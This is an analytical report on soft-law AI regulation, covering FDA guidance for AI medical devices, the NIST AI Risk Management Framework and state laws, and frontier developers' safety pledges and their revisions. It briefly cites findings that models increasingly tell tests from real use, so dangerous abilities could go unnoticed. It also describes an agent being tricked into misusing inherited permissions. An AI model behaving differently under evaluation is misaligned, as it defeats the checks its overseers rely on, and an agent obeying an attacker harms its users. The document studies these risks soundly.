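This defence is only partly convincing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the demographic characteristics of study patients were not reported for 95.5 per cent of devices. According to the paper, summaries can omit things that reviewers saw but should contain most of the safety and efficacy data. Trial registers provide a separate check because they can show studies that a summary leaves out. Only 3 of 1,059 authorised AI devices for radiology had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Companies may have run studies that they didn't register, and the 510(k) route doesn't normally require a trial of this kind. Still, evidence of benefit to patients is probably scarce in the full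 applications too.

The sample summary in the 2025 draft could raise these scores quickly if companies copied it. Doctors and hospitals would then find it easier to compare products. But higher scores wouldn't by themselves mean that companies were testing their devices better.

### Why guidance can help the firms that come later

The best evidence from medical devices suggests that soft law can favour later entrants over the first, nearly the opposite of the protection for incumbents that critics worry about. The economist Ariel Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first company to enter a new category of high-risk device spent 34 per cent longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies waits of roughly 28 months for the first company and 21 for the others. She estimates that a delay of this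 length costs at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found that being first was an advantage with the regulator.

Stern found that approval times for new devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. Some of her evidence comes from implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, it put some modified versions in new categories. The first devices in these categories were delayed even though the agency had been reviewing defibrillators for years, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. The main difficulty seems to have been that neither the agency nor the applicants knew what an application for the new category should contain.

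The FDA can answer that question by publishing guidance. An early version of the study, which looked at nine types of device, found that later entrants' approval times fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA issued guidance (described in Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*). The drop ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents.

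The first company bears the expense of finding out what evidence the FDA wants. It proposes a study, learns that the FDA wants a longer follow-up or a different comparison, and runs the study again. The FDA also learns what to ask for. Once the agency writes this down in guidance, the second company can learn it without the same expense. Without guidance, more of that knowledge would stay with the first company and its consultants.

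Nine device types are a small sample, and the FDA chose when to issue guidance. It may have done so just when it had learned enough to work faster anyway, in which case some of the improvement would have come without the guidance. The defibrillator case makes it less likely that the FDA's experience explains all of the improvement. Stern also measured time to approval, which doesn't show whether the devices approved faster were as safe.

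Guidance that helps later entrants probably helps many small firms, because financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 per cent less common among first entrants than among later ones. But a later entrant may also be a very large company that waited for another to go first.

AI devices may benefit less from guidance than stents did. Guidance on a stent can specify which tests to run, but the 2025 draft covers all AI devices, so it can't specify how many strokes a company's software should find. Later entrants also get some help from the 510(k) route even without guidance, because they can compare their device with one the FDA has already authorised.

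### Fixed costs and small firms

The contrary argument is that documentation is a heavier burden for small companies, because its cost doesn't depend much on how many devices a company sells. Suppose preparing everything the FDA recommends for an AI device costs $1 million. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that will earn $100 million from the device, but 25 per cent for one that will earn $4 million, and at that share the product may no longer be worth developing. A large company can also reuse its procedures and staff for the next device. This argument applies to any framework that calls for the same work from every firm, and it is strongest when most of the work is paperwork that doesn't shrink with the product.

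*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) gives the best evidence that approval costs fall hardest on small and inexperienced device makers. Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved 12 established types of device, including soft contact lenses, from its strictest class to the middle one. In a 2010 survey he cites, mostly young companies reported average FDA-related costs of $75 million for a device that needed premarket approval and $24 million for one that went through 510(k).

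Companies submitted far more new devices after these changes. Submissions rose by about 850 per cent among the quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA review, compared with about 50 per cent among the quarter with the most. The number of completely new firms per device type rose sevenfold, though only from about one per decade to seven. The smallest firms also increased their patenting most. In Rogers's data, a firm's size had no correlation with its experience of the FDA, so being small and not knowing the regulator appear to be separate disadvantages. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of European rules, also finds that lack of regulatory knowledge is an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups.

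Rogers measured the effect of removing binding requirements. His results show that approval costs can keep small firms out, but not how much of those costs comes from guidance, which accounts for only part of them.

This example, again with invented numbers, combines the two effects. Without guidance, a newcomer has a 50 per cent chance of running the wrong study and having to spend $4 million on another, an expected cost of $2 million. Clear guidance cuts the chance to 10 per cent, which saves $1.6 million, but adds $1 million of documentation, so the newcomer is $0.6 million better off. An experienced company had only a 15 per cent chance of running the wrong study, so the same guidance saves it $0.2 million and leaves it $0.8 million worse off. If the guidance is vague and cuts the newcomer's chance of a mistake only to 40 per cent, it saves $0.4 million but still adds $1 million of documentation.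 The newcomer then loses $0.6 million, which a small firm is poorly placed to bear.

So the FDA could probably help small AI companies more by writing specific guidance for common products, such as software that detects strokes, than by shortening its general recommendations. It could also require less of these companies. Rogers found no significant rise in serious adverse events after the FDA moved devices out of the strictest class, although his preferred estimate suggests more hospitalisations. When it moved lower-risk devices from the middle class to the lightest, serious events fell, probably because their makers lost a legal defence against injured patients. But the safety results were better for older technologies. He estimates that moving a device out of the strictest class stops making it less safe once the technology is about 30 years old, and moving it out of the middle class does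 so at about 63 years. The FDA authorised its first machine-learning device in 1995, and most of those now on sale are only a few years old.

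## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency in the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Device makers follow FDA guidance closely because they need the FDA's permission to sell, but AI companies don't need permission from NIST, which has no AI inspectors and can't fine them. Any legal force the framework has comes from other institutions that choose to refer to it. State legislatures have written it into law, and lawyers cite it when they advise clients on what a careful AI company does.

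### What the framework contains

In 2020, Congress passed a law directing NIST to write the framework. NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. That is more consultation than an agency normally needs for a legislative rule, which requires only one published proposal.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size, in any industry, that build or use AI. It divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers the organisation itself, including who is responsible for AI risks and how staff learn to handle them. *Map* means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. *Measure* is mostly testing, before release and regularly afterwards. *Manage* means acting on the results, including deciding whether to go ahead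 with the system.

Suppose an employer wants software to shortlist job applicants. To govern the risk, it puts a named executive in charge. It maps the risks and notes that the software might reject qualified older people too often. It then measures rejection rates by age among applicants with similar qualifications. Finally, it manages the risk by deciding whether the gap is small enough to use the software and making sure someone can switch it off if the gap grows.

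The functions break down into 72 short statements of what an organisation should achieve. NIST says these are not a checklist, and organisations may choose among them. NIST neither certifies organisations for following them nor sets a *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk an organisation will accept to reach its goals. Where no law or industry rule supplies one, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself. NIST is firmer about extreme cases, such as catastrophic risks. It says development and deployment should then stop until the organisation can manage the danger, though the organisation still decides whether its system is such a case.

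In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, on the risks particular to generative AI. NIST is now revising the 2023 framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### What state laws do with it

A legislature can give a voluntary text legal force by making it part of a legal duty, or by offering some protection to companies that follow it. The protection may be an *affirmative defence*, which lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts, even if it broke the law. *Incentives or Obligations?* (Fryc, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, surveys state laws of both kinds and describes Texas as giving a defence to companies that comply with NIST's framework.

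The statute itself is narrower. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. A company that finds the violation through an internal review is protected only if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It doesn't have to follow any framework if it finds the violation through its own testing or a complaint, or if it fixes the problem within 60 days of the attorney general's notice, provides evidence of the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

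The Texas law also mostly bans deliberate conduct, such as building a system intended to encourage suicide. Good risk management probably won't protect a company that has done that. A company can use the defence only against the attorney general, who can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, and not against an injured customer who sues under another law. So Texas gives companies a fairly small reason to adopt the framework, though it does give them a reason to test.

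Colorado's original law went further by making NIST's voluntary framework part of the test for a legal duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered companies that use AI in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Most of them would have needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, an international standard called ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent, and also in light of the company's size and the data it used.

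The same law offered an affirmative defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and the ISO standard, or with an equivalent. The company had to prove this, and it is not obvious how it could have proved compliance with NIST's framework, since NIST lets organisations choose which parts to use.

Colorado offers no evidence on this, because these duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026. It then replaced the law before they began, after critics said that they would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 2027 and doesn't mention NIST or any risk framework. Companies will have to tell people when software materially influences an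 important decision about them, explain bad outcomes, keep records, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

A company that adopted NIST's framework only to satisfy Colorado therefore spent money on a defence that no longer exists, though the work may have made its software safer. Any company that complies early with a rule takes this risk, because the legislature can rewrite the rule even after the governor has signed it.

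Other states refer to outside standards more loosely. According to Fryc, California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether and to what extent they use national and international standards, so a developer can comply without following any particular standard. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes such standards into account.

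The Texas law and Colorado's original law both refer to the latest version of NIST's framework. This keeps them up to date, but it also means that NIST can change what counts as good practice in Texas without a vote by any Texas legislator. Texans can comment on NIST's drafts, but they can't vote out the people who write them. People might object to this because of the revision now under way. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The 2023 version has a section on workforce diversity and inclusion, so the revision may well change more than technical details.

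### Contracts

A contract can make the framework binding on a single company. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software and the contract requires the supplier to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If the supplier doesn't, the hospital can sue for breach of contract. But the framework sets no minimum requirements, so the supplier can argue that almost any programme follows it. A better clause would name the parts of the framework that matter, require test results before each major update, and let the hospital refuse a version that fails.

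National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that federal contractors already have to show in their proposals that they align with the framework, though it doesn't cite a particular contract. Customers like these contractors can pass such requirements on to AI companies that no regulator supervises, much as banks can pass their examiners' demands on to the companies that sell them models.

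### What courts have decided

A person harmed by an AI product may sue for *negligence*, arguing that the company failed to take reasonable care. The court then has to decide what reasonable care would have been. An expert for the injured person might testify that careful companies evaluate their systems regularly, and cite NIST's framework as support. That testimony would make a company that never evaluated its system look careless, but a company that did could cite the same text in its defence. The framework is only evidence, so a jury may find a company careful or careless whether or not it followed the framework.

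Courts have long used voluntary standards like this one in other fields. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court, which said in 2000, in a case about a child's injury on a school playground, that industry standards are often highly probative of the standard of care. In a 2012 suit against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as relevant but not conclusive.

Standards can also matter under *strict liability*, where the injured person has to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Most states let companies present industry standards as evidence in these cases. Meeting industry standards often helps a company avoid *punitive damages*, the extra money a court may award to punish very bad conduct. But courts have made exceptions, for instance where a manufacturer that met the standards knew about a remaining danger and neither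 fixed it nor warned anyone.

Fryc goes further and writes that courts already rely on NIST's framework and others like it to decide what counts as reasonable care. The cases cited in the article don't show this. Six of the seven predate the framework, so the courts couldn't have applied it. The seventh is a 2025 decision in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which Fryc cites as an example of plaintiffs treating a chatbot as a defective product.

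A court would probably let a jury hear about NIST's framework, since there seems to be no good reason to admit playground guidelines but exclude a federal agency's advice on AI. Its influence on a verdict is much harder to predict. The framework doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what failure rate is too high, and a negligence case over an AI system is likely to depend on those questions.

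### A memo and a test

Under one of the 72 statements, an organisation should regularly evaluate its AI system for safety risks and show before release that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Two companies might each sell a homework chatbot to teenagers, both knowing that some pupils will mention suicide and that a bad reply could do terrible harm.

Company A writes in a policy memo that it has a low tolerance for safety risks, that staff evaluate the chatbot regularly, and that a committee reviews the results. An employee tries a few dozen conversations and sees nothing alarming, and the committee approves the launch.

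Company B decides in March that it won't release the chatbot if more than 0.5 per cent of test conversations about suicide end in a reply that its clinical advisers judge dangerous. In April it runs 2,000 such conversations and 26 fail, or 1.3 per cent. It cancels its May launch, retrains the model, and tests the new version on 2,000 conversations that the developers haven't seen. This time 3 fail, or 0.15 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval reaches only about 0.44 per cent, so the company can be fairly confident that the new version meets its threshold on conversations like these. It launches in July, after missing the exam season.

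Testing can also be box-checking if the test is too small to find the problem. If Company B had run only 200 conversations and seen no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as 1.8 per cent.

Both companies can truthfully say that they have a safety policy, a process for approving releases and an evaluation. To tell them apart, a judge or buyer should ask for:

- the failure threshold, with proof that the company set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it could have picked a number that its product already met
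- the full test results, including the failures, and proof that they come from the version the company released
- the names of the people who could have stopped the launch, and whether they were independent of the developers
- records of any release that the company delayed or cancelled because of a test

The last of these is probably the most persuasive. A memo takes little effort to write, but Company B gave up two months of sales, and a company has little reason to do that for show. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can usually demand such records. A buyer has to ask for them before signing a contract, but it can also write its own test conversations and keep them secret from the supplier.

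Company B's records could also hurt it in court, because they prove that it knew about three dangerous replies when it launched. If a later reply of the same kind harms a pupil, the family's lawyer may argue that the company knew of the danger and didn't fix it. Courts have allowed punitive damages in similar situations. Company A has no such records. It should still do worse on reasonable care, since it barely tested, but a nervous lawyer might advise a client not to test too thoroughly or write too much down.

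A safe harbour can correct this incentive if it rewards companies that look for failures. Texas does so, but only in cases brought by the attorney general. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would go further. They would protect developers from product liability suits if they test their systems in line with industry best practices and give the state a data sheet that includes the results of *red-teaming*, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. The state would learn about failures that companies might otherwise keep quiet or never look for. But injured people could lose a claim because the company had followed practices that its own industry considers good enough.

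### Flexibility and its cost

There is a good case for leaving the thresholds out. An error rate that is fine for film recommendations would be unacceptable for drug doses, and NIST was writing for both. As NIST points out, experts don't agree on how to measure AI risks, and companies can game a crude measure. Any number fixed in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, would probably be a poor fit for the AI agents sold now. Small companies can also start with the few parts of the framework they can afford. But a law that required compliance with the whole text would remove that freedom and bring back the fixed costs that burden small device makers. Colorado's original law addressed this problem by exempting some companies with fewer than 50 employees from its risk management duty.

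The objection is that a company can follow a process standard without making its product any safer. If Company B had set its threshold at 1.5 per cent, it could have released the first version of its chatbot and still claimed to be within its tolerance. About half of the framework's 72 statements call for documentation, which is usually the cheapest part of the work. NIST admits that the framework won't by itself give organisations the right incentives.

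A company's incentive to fake compliance depends on what it gets for following the framework. If it uses the framework only to organise its own work, it has little reason to fake anything. If a legislature offers legal protection in return, or a large customer requires compliance before buying, the paperwork becomes valuable even when the company does little to manage risk. Lawmakers could reduce this problem and keep most of the flexibility by letting each company choose its threshold but requiring it to record the number before testing and to disclose the results. Regulators who know a particular use well, such as the FDA for software that detects strokes, could set the threshold themselves.

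In August 2026 NIST published a draft on the testing problem, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations, in place of one-size-fits-all tests. This should help a company like B, which wants to test properly and may not know how. It will have less effect on a company like A if that company still decides for itself what to test for.

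### Evidence that it works

In 2023 NIST left open, for future work, whether its framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and encouraged users to check for themselves. Its website collects examples of organisations that use the framework. These are evidence of adoption but not of safer AI, because the examples probably reflect a selection effect and have no comparison group. A survey asking companies whether they use the framework would have much the same weakness, because users would say yes whether or not it had made their AI safer.

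Under the framework, organisations should determine whether each system ought to proceed. A better study would measure how often companies rejected or delayed systems before and after adopting the framework, and compare them with companies that didn't adopt it. A company that has approved every system it reviewed may have excellent systems, but its reviewers may also have no real power. Certifying management systems had no clear effect in the chemical industry, which is a reason for caution here.

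### Draft standards for AI agents

NIST's work on AI agents, which can buy things or change code for their users, is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It asked for information on security threats to agents and published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. Comments on both were due by early April. NIST also planned meetings on the obstacles to using AI in health care, finance and education.

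Suppose an employee with access to payroll files asks an AI agent to book a meeting room. If the agent inherits all of the employee's permissions, it can read those files, and so can an attacker who tricks it. A standard might recommend giving the agent a narrow permission that expires once the room is booked, recording what it does, and ensuring someone can cut off its access partway through. Lawyers began telling companies to prepare for NIST's guidance while NIST was still asking how to do these things.

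National Law Review advises companies to list all their agents now and revise their contracts with suppliers. It expects guidance for particular industries to start appearing by the end of 2026 and regulators to adopt it in 2027. Following this advice means complying with a standard that doesn't exist yet, but some of the advice is sensible whatever NIST decides, because a company needs to know which agents it has and how to switch them off. Rebuilding login systems around a guess about what NIST will prefer would be much riskier.

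Many companies don't seem to have done even the basics. The same article cites a report by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 14.4 per cent of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. The article doesn't describe the sample or define full approval, and Gravitee sells tools for managing agents, so the figure is at best a rough baseline.

Early standards work can also favour particular companies. NIST has shown interest in the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced and which Microsoft and others also use to connect agents to data. If NIST builds its guidelines around the protocol, companies that already use it will have less to change. This advantage should be smaller than with a proprietary method, because the protocol is open and competitors can adopt it without paying for a licence.

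The article, published in February 2026, calls the path from voluntary standard to legal obligation "predictable" and cites Colorado's use of the 2023 framework as an example. By the end of May, Colorado had removed the framework from its law.

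## Safety pledges by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

NIST wrote its framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have also made safety promises, usually at a government's request. In July 2023 they promised the White House that they would test their models and guard them against theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they promised to publish what they would do if a model became too dangerous. Since January 2026, California has required the largest of them to publish such a policy and follow it.

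### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- red-team their models, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks
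- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run the model without the company's safeguards
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise audio and images made by AI
- publish what their models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
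- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The three-page document set no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that signed it committed to very little until it built one. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

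In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, tries to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator that it met, judging by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion.

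The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which is worrying because nobody can recall a stolen model. The paper's text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, but the table gives it full marks, so the average score was either 17 or 23 per cent. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

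Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

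The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Signing early doesn't seem to have mattered much by itself. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74 per cent. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average. The six Forum members can also afford to employ people to write safety reports.

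The study can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because it has no baseline from before July 2023. Some of the conduct it rewards probably predates the pledge. For instance, the commitment on reporting weaknesses mentions the companies' existing bounty programmes.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and a company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to publish the details. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much of the pledge an outsider could confirm 17 months after it began, which was about half. The researchers recommend that future pledges require a public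 progress report, perhaps after six months.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including several that had made no promises to the White House, such as xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. A few more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explaining what it would do if a model reached them. Each also pledged not to develop or release a model if it couldn't bring the risks below those thresholds.

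In an if-then commitment, a company states what it will do if a specified event occurs. For example, it might promise that if its tests show that a model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, it will withhold the model until its filters block 99 per cent of requests for such help. Outsiders could hold the company to that promise much more easily than to a promise to "consider additional safeguards as appropriate", which the company could keep by considering safeguards and adding none.

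The deadline for publishing a safety framework was the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic had already published one in September 2023, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with one in September 2024. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and its final text that August. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It doesn't place IBM or Samsung in either group. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, never signed.

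Most signatories published something, a better record than American makers of automated vehicles had with their safety reports. A specific deadline and a short public list of signatories probably helped, because anyone could see who was late.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and most of the co-authors worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance, which covers decision-making and oversight. A framework scored 0 on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50 per cent if it covered it moderately well, and 100 per cent if there was almost no room for improvement. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher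 than tentative wording such as "we may".

The median was 18 per cent. Eight of the companies also appear in the White House study, and the two sets of scores can be compared:

| Company | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Content of the safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
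| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The scores in the second column are lower mainly because the criteria are harder, so comparing scores between the columns is not very informative. The order is similar in both, which is mildly reassuring about the two studies. G42, an Emirati company, came third on framework content with 24 per cent. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

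The frameworks were strongest on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could check. Companies usually relied on the words "severe" and "acceptable". None had a real process for finding kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed. The median score for preventing a model from escaping its developers' control was 6 per cent.

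A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best answers would score 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Boards, risk officers and auditors are long established, so companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis even the best answers would score only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

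A company can publish a good framework and not follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company may also do more than it publishes. It is easier to promise strict measures against dangerous capabilities if your models are nowhere near having them, which may be why some smaller developers scored well on particular criteria. Other ratings differ because they cover more than the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

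The frameworks also depend on tests that detect when a model has crossed a threshold, and such tests are getting harder to run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The company would then not know that its promise applied.

### How the promises have changed

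Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies, using every public version that could be found. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. When they are included, a little under half of all the changes weakened a commitment. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. Counting changes also gives a reworded sentence about record-keeping the same weight as a dropped promise to stop development. The study is therefore good evidence that companies have loosened many specific promises, but much weaker evidence that the frameworks as a whole require less than before.

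Google DeepMind loosened one of its commitments without removing it. An earlier version of its safety framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions in the next version, which dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". Critics therefore no longer have a definite benchmark to test against data.

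Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64 per cent of the changes, the account didn't make clear exactly what had changed and in which direction (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69), and for 30 per cent it gave no hint of the change. Companies failed to spell out 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. The difference needn't be deliberate, since whoever writes the announcement may be proudest of what is new. These percentages exclude xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

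The classification is somewhat uncertain. An AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When other models repeated part of the work, they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more about which changes weakened a pledge.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

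Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks and has changed the most often. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into levels, with stricter security and testing required as Anthropic's models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. By Zhu's count, it weakened, removed or relocated 47 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 22. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy provided for an officer responsible for carrying it out, a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures. But outside observers thought the May revision weakened several commitments, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside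 body could object or demand a justification.

The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and turned some of its planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including the research organisation RAND's demanding standard for protecting model weights. It did not lower any safeguard already in use, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

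In exchange, the company promised two new kinds of document. A *risk report* assesses the overall danger from its models, which goes further than its existing reports on individual models. A *safety roadmap* lists what the company plans to achieve. The policy also provides for outside experts to review risk reports. An April 2026 amendment strengthened this by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), issued in July, has the same main sections.

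Anthropic said it dropped the pause because of competition. It argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if other developers matched them, since a pause by Anthropic alone would leave less careful companies in front. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says they pushed for it for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

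The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. That seems too strong, because Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why at length, when it could have kept the old text and found an excuse later. But the critics have a point, because a commitment to pause matters mainly when a company's rivals aren't pausing, and Anthropic decided it couldn't keep its commitment in that case.

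Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 also had gaps. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, but it didn't publish one for this version. Zhu found 86 substantive changes, including 27 that the company's explanation didn't mention even indirectly. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

### Shared norms or a race to the bottom

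Supporters of pledges can point to how fast frontier safety frameworks spread, from one company in September 2023 to twelve by the end of 2025. Some evidence also suggests that companies acted on them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The frameworks are meant to produce this response. The companies might have added the safeguards anyway for fear of a scandal, but a threshold written in advance probably made it harder for anyone inside the company to explain away the test results.

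The contrary view is that safety costs money, so rivals can undercut a company that spends more on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 directly supports this, although Anthropic would say it is only recognising the facts. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released.

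This can be reasonable in a single case, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if companies do it repeatedly, everyone's standards can fall. Suppose one company's filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests. A rival releases a model that stops 94 per cent because the added risk is small, and the first company then releases one that stops 93 per cent. After ten such steps, the filters stop 85 per cent, and three times as many dangerous requests get through as at the start, even though each release was only one percentage point worse than the one before.

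Whether competition leads AI companies to race may depend on how dangerous racing is and how quickly they can detect a rival doing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at full speed or at a slower, safe pace. Racing brings a firm more business but risks a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits. Each firm learns what the other is doing only after a delay, and if it finds its rival has been racing, it races too.

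Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 20 per cent. The safe pace halves both effects, and the firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year. These numbers are invented, but with a constant yearly risk the paper's formulas then give the following results:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe from racing | Can both firms keep to the safe pace? |
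|---|---|
| Below 5% | No |
| 6% | Only if each would detect racing within about 8 months |
| 10% | Only if each would detect racing within about 4 years |
| 15% or more | Yes, however long detection takes |

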